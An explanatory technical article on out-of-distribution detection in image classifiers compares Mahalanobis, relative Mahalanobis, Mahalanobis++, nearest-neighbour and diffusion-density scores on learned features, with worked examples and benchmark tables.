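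The remaining disagreement is about real photographs, whose true density nobody can compute. It seems far more plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have separate supports than that a source of animal and vehicle photographs also produces cropped house numbers, so a perfect density model would probably detect the house numbers. But a better held-out likelihood would not show that a model was getting closer to the true density on those images, since an error of 2^−4000 is enough to spoil the ranking. The case for model error is weaker for blurred or low-contrast photographs. These do occur among ordinary photographs and vary less than sharp ones, so their true density might also be higher.

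## Do distances and densities work better in a network's learned features?

Distances and densities usually detect novel images much better in the features of a trained network than in pixels. Ding and colleagues trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, which gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, and another on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave SVHN a lower likelihood. In a similar experiment with features, Järve and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.933 for this pair, whereas the diffusion model that Kamkari and colleagues trained on pixels scored 0.064. But the improvement depends heavily on the network, and with some networks distances and densities do worse than chance.

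### What changes when pixels become features

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, and the last one computes a raw output for each class. The features are usually the inputs to that last layer. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, has 512 of them, and the transformer ViT-B/16 has 768, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has 150,528 pixel values.

The effective number of dimensions can be much lower still. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found in early experiments that one direction held 54.9% of the variance of a network's features. By the earlier formula for unequal variances, those features have at most 1/0.549², or about 3.3, effective dimensions.

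Features also depend more on what an image shows than pixel values do. The last layer can only compute weighted sums of the features, so training has to produce features whose weighted sums separate dogs from lorries. Many convolutional networks also average each feature over all positions in the image. Shifting the striped image from the earlier example by one pixel would therefore hardly change these averages, although it would change every pixel.

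### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to features. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its features f.
2. Compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c.
3. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together.
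4. For a new image, compute (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) for every class. The smallest result is the novelty score.

Sharing one covariance matrix between the classes keeps the number of estimates manageable. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, and some networks have 2,048 features. The covariance matrix of a single class would have no inverse, because 1,200 images can't vary in 2,048 independent directions. The 1.2 million images from all the classes are enough to estimate the shared matrix.

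*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the method to linear discriminant analysis, an old classification technique. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the log-density of class c is

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

plus terms that are the same for every class. This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is exactly what the last layer of a classifier computes before the softmax. Gaussian features would therefore lead to an ordinary softmax classifier. The reverse doesn't follow, since features of many other shapes can also give a good softmax classifier.

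Lee and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as the softmax or better. The survey takes this as support for the assumption. But the check mostly tests whether the class means are in the right places, while a novelty detector depends on how the features are distributed far from those means.

The full method first changes each pixel very slightly in whichever direction brings the image closer to its nearest class, much as Liang and colleagues' method alters an image before scoring it. It then calculates distances at several layers and combines them with weights from a logistic regression. *E-ADDA* (2022) quotes Lee and colleagues' results as a detection accuracy of 95.75%, compared with 91.08% for Liang and colleagues' method and 85.06% for low softmax confidence. However, fitting the regression's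 weights requires both familiar and novel examples, and a novelty detector usually has only familiar ones. Later work mostly uses only the last layer's input, which avoids this problem.

### Subtracting the distance to the whole dataset

In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to improve the detection of near-OOD inputs. It fits a second Gaussian to the features of all the training images, ignoring their classes. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the overall mean, each measured with its own covariance matrix. Like the likelihood ratios described earlier, this score compares a specific model with a general one.

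Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The whole dataset has a variance of 1 in the second direction but 10 in the first, because the class means differ there. The table gives the squared distances for three inputs.

| Input | To nearest class | To whole dataset | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
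| (3, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 4), unusual in the second direction | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |

The second direction doesn't affect the relative score, because both Gaussians have the same variance there and the two terms cancel. This can help a lot when there are many such directions. With 500 of them, the distance to the nearest class varies by about 32 from one familiar input to the next, which hides most of the effect of lying halfway between the classes. For inputs that lie halfway, the distance has an AUROC of about 0.57, while the relative score has an AUROC of almost 1. The disadvantage is that the relative score makes (3, 4) look as familiar as the centre of a class.

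### Nearest neighbours on normalized features

Sun and colleagues returned to the k-nearest-neighbour distance in 2022. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, describe the method, which differs from the basic k-nearest-neighbour detector in two ways:

- It works on network features, and it divides each feature vector by its length so that all of them have length 1.
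- It sets the threshold from the reference images instead of held-out ones. It finds the distance from each reference vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others, and places the threshold so that a chosen share α of these distances lies above it.

After normalization, only the direction of a feature vector matters. The squared distance between two normalized vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, end up at distance zero. When Rainey and colleagues set α to 1%, their procedure flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images of familiar kinds, close to the intended rate.

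The method doesn't assume that the features form any particular shape, and it doesn't need labels once the network is trained, but it has to store the reference features. For ImageNet, with 768 features per image and four bytes per number, they take about 3.7 gigabytes. The class means and shared covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis method take about 5.4 megabytes.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that needs much less storage than keeping every reference vector. They divide each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of every monitored variable in each cluster. For a new image, they count how many values fall outside the ranges of each cluster in the predicted class, and use the lowest count as the novelty score.

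### How feature length misleads the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance works very well with some networks and badly with others that classify equally well. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers trained on ImageNet, using NINCO, a set of OOD images screened to exclude ImageNet classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 with a classification accuracy of 84.5% and 58.2% for a SwinV2-B with an accuracy of 87.1%, so the more accurate network missed nearly twice as many novel images.

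Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary, as with the thin Gaussian shell. Samples they drew from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2 features did have nearly constant lengths. The lengths of the real features varied much more, both within and between classes, with many extreme values.

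Unequal spread causes errors because the classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 in some direction, so the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A novel input 4 units from the mean of the tight class is four of that class's standard deviations away, but scores only 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary input of the loose class, two of its standard deviations from the mean, scores 36/5 = 7.2 and so is rated more novel. The local outlier factor addressed the same weakness in plain neighbour distances.

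Short feature vectors can also look too familiar even when all the classes have equal spread. Suppose a class follows a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, with its mean 10 standard deviations from the origin. In units of standard deviations, a familiar input has an average squared distance of 1,024 from the mean. Halving its feature vector reduces that average to about 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 1,024 = 281. The halved vector is well inside the shell where the familiar inputs lie, so it looks more familiar than almost all of them.

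Müller and Hein observed this pattern in the SwinV2 network. Images with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether they were familiar or not. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. Black and single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so the detector tends to accept them as familiar. The bias towards simple images that makes pixel likelihoods unreliable can therefore persist in feature space.

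The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances, and requires no retraining. On the SwinV2 network, it reduced the FPR95 for NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also made the variances of different classes more similar and brought the distribution of the features closer to a Gaussian.

They tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet, each on five OOD sets. The table gives the average FPR95 for six of these networks and for all 44. "Normalized" means the features are scaled to length 1.

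| Network | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized | Relative | Relative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 36.5% | 31.2% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 55.9% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
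| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| **Average of all 44** | **52.7%** | **48.9%** | **42.5%** | **34.9%** | **41.8%** | **38.9%** |

(The first four networks had also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. Contrastive training teaches a network to give images of the same class similar features.)

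Normalization improved the Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions were transformers trained with "augreg", a combination of image alterations and regularization. Their feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. The normalized version was the best of all methods for 30 networks. A separate test used 17 kinds of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of them with the SwinV2 network and on 14 with a network based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none with either network.

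On average, the relative distance was hardly better than the ordinary one, at 41.8% against 42.5%, but on NINCO alone its average was 4.6 points lower. The larger gain on NINCO fits the relative distance's original purpose, since NINCO is a near-OOD set. Normalizing the features helped more on both measures.

### Fitting a density to features

If density estimates fail on images only because pixels are a poor representation, a good density model of the features should work. Ding and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model on feature vectors from ImageNet, the familiar data, and using its likelihood as the score. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, because each vector has only 768 numbers, far fewer than an image.

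The table compares its average AUROC over four OOD sets with that of two simpler scores. The last three encoders (the networks that compute the features) learned without class labels, so the class-wise Mahalanobis distance isn't available for them.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Diffusion density |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Swin-B | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.916 |
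| DeiT | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.829 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.832 |
| RepVGG | 0.878 | 0.861 | 0.820 |
| BiT | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.817 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | – | 0.932 |
| DINO | 0.873 | – | 0.872 |
| MAE | 0.666 | – | 0.638 |

The density model is competitive on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. On ViT-B/16, a version that also used the predicted class reached 0.964, slightly better than every other method compared. The density model does worse on the three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT), which have 2,048 to 2,560 features. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks may need a larger density model.

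The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of score. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and its features gave poor results with every method. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, all three label-free methods that Ding and colleagues tried with MAE scored below 0.5. So novel inputs can look more familiar than the training data in feature space too.

Ding and colleagues found the same dependence in medical images, with healthy tissue as the familiar data and tumours as the novel inputs. Three different scores all reached between 0.88 and 0.90 with an encoder trained on tissue samples, but only about 0.61 with DINO, which had trained on ordinary photographs.

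Järve and colleagues ran a similar test on features from ResNet-18 classifiers, comparing the diffusion model with simpler density estimates. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, separated by a slash. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
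| Single Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 / 0.648 | 0.636 / 0.751 | 0.649 / 0.658 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 / 0.608 | 0.553 / 0.553 | 0.507 / 0.508 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

The diffusion model was clearly the best density estimate on the CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet-200 it was close to chance for near-OOD images and worse than a single Gaussian that ignores correlations. Järve and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. The nearest-neighbour score beat every density estimate on every dataset.

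Ranking by neighbour distance is the same as ranking by a simple density estimate, and a kernel estimate with suitably narrow bumps should give a similar order. The gap between 0.596 and 0.906 on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from the width of the bumps and the normalization of the features, so we can conclude little from it about density estimation in general.

Zhang and colleagues found that a pixel model with a worse fit can detect novelty better than the true density. Ding and colleagues saw no sign of this in DINOv2 features. They trained diffusion models with many settings, and the models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out familiar features also detected OOD images better. If this holds for other encoders, developers could choose a density model by this likelihood, without any OOD examples, which they can't safely do with pixels.

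Both papers conclude that likelihood isn't inherently flawed as a score. Their results support this for certain encoders, but also suggest that performance depends mostly on the encoder. On ViT-B/16, the class-wise Mahalanobis distance, which fits only Gaussians, does about as well as either diffusion model.

### Which score suits which network

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tested whether the arrangement of a network's features can be used to predict which score will work. It measured how close each network was to full neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. In a fully collapsed network, all the training images of a class have the same features, the class means are equally far apart, and each class's weights in the last layer point in the same direction as its mean.

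The study compared 22 scores on small convolutional networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned transformers. The convolutional networks were strongly collapsed, and the best score depended on how different the novel images were:

- For near-OOD images, scores computed from the raw class outputs did best, such as the largest output.
- For more distant images, scores that compare the features with class prototypes or with the boundaries between classes did best.

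The transformers had collapsed much less. For them, no single kind of score did best on near-OOD images. On more distant images, the best scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary.

Normalizing the features improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers, but the normalized distance was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet networks, though, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. Müller and Hein also found a larger benefit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, so a developer working with a small dataset shouldn't expect the same gain.

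The training method also changed the ranking. One method, Deep Gamblers, lets a classifier decline to choose a class during training. For convolutional networks trained this way, the Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores on far-OOD images, but it wasn't for those trained with the other two methods.

Removing the directions in which the features vary least improved the Mahalanobis distance on the convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons. This makes sense because the distance divides by the variance in each direction, so small irregularities in a low-variance direction can dominate it.

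The study then trained a predictor to choose a shortlist of scores using only measurements of collapse, with no OOD images. The predictor was trained on one convolutional design (VGG-13) and applied to another (ResNet-18), where it reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55–80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. But on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. For now, the method seems useful only when the networks it is trained on and applied to are closely related.

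A simple division between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't explain the other comparisons either. Nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet-50d that Ding and colleagues used, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on Müller and Hein's ordinary ResNet-50. In Ray's tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours averaged an AUROC of 0.897 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.679.

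Researchers also disagree about whether collapse itself helps. Collapse tightens each class, which leaves more empty space between classes where novel inputs can stand out. But it also removes variation within each class, and some novelty may be visible only in that variation. *A Systematic Analysis* cites experiments by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection.

Ray reports the opposite. A training penalty that pulls features towards their class mean raised classification accuracy slightly but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence, because each version was trained only once for this comparison. Five runs of the version with the penalty varied by about 0.009, so the difference could be chance. The detector also included a small network trained to recognise SVHN images as novel, and the test included other SVHN images.

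### What the encoder discards

A detector that sees only the features can't distinguish two images with identical features. Suppose a network classifies 2×2-pixel images by whether the top or bottom row is brighter. Its first feature is the sum of the top row minus the sum of the bottom row, or zero if the difference is negative. The second is the same with the rows swapped. In every training image, the two pixels in each row are equally bright.

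| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | (1.6, 0) |
| Novel | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.0 | (1.6, 0) |

The top row of the second image is uneven, which never happens in the training data. A density model of the pixels could easily detect this. But the two images map to the same point in feature space, so the Mahalanobis distance, the neighbour distance and any density give them the same score. Training doesn't reward the network for keeping the difference between left and right, because that difference doesn't help to classify the training images.

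Real networks must merge images in the same way. There are 2^1,204,224 possible images with 150,528 values of 256 levels each, but a list of 768 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, can take at most 2^24,576 values. Most of the merged images look like static, but the rest may differ in important ways.

Features from earlier layers can restore some of the lost information, since they respond more to texture and colour. The average AUROC was 0.927 when Ray used only the last group of layers, and 0.937 to 0.948 in the versions that also used an earlier group.

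Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, point out that normalization also discards information about the length of the feature vector. They add a nearest-neighbour score on normalized last-layer features to a Mahalanobis score based on the largest and smallest values at every layer. Those values retain some information about magnitude. For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.911, only slightly above the 0.906 for nearest neighbours alone.

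Near-OOD images remain difficult for every score. With the ConvNeXtV2-B network, Mahalanobis++ accepted 1.3% of iNaturalist images but 46.9% of images in SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. Müller and Hein compared 14 scores on three networks, and every score accepted at least 45.9% of the SSB-hard images. Part of this difficulty may come from the test data, because they note that most of these OOD sets contain some images of familiar classes.

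The result can even change between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy noise added, then applied the nearest-neighbour detector to the same kind of images without the noise. They examined four networks closely. The detector flagged 48% of the clean images using one network's features and 92% using another's. More than half of the clean images were training images before the noise was added. All four networks still classified most of the clean images correctly.

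Flagging an image as novel therefore didn't mean the classifier would get it wrong. The detector flagged far fewer real radar images, between 16% and 32%, although the networks classified them less accurately than the clean simulated ones. On radar images taken from a much steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images, 96%, was also the most accurate of the four.
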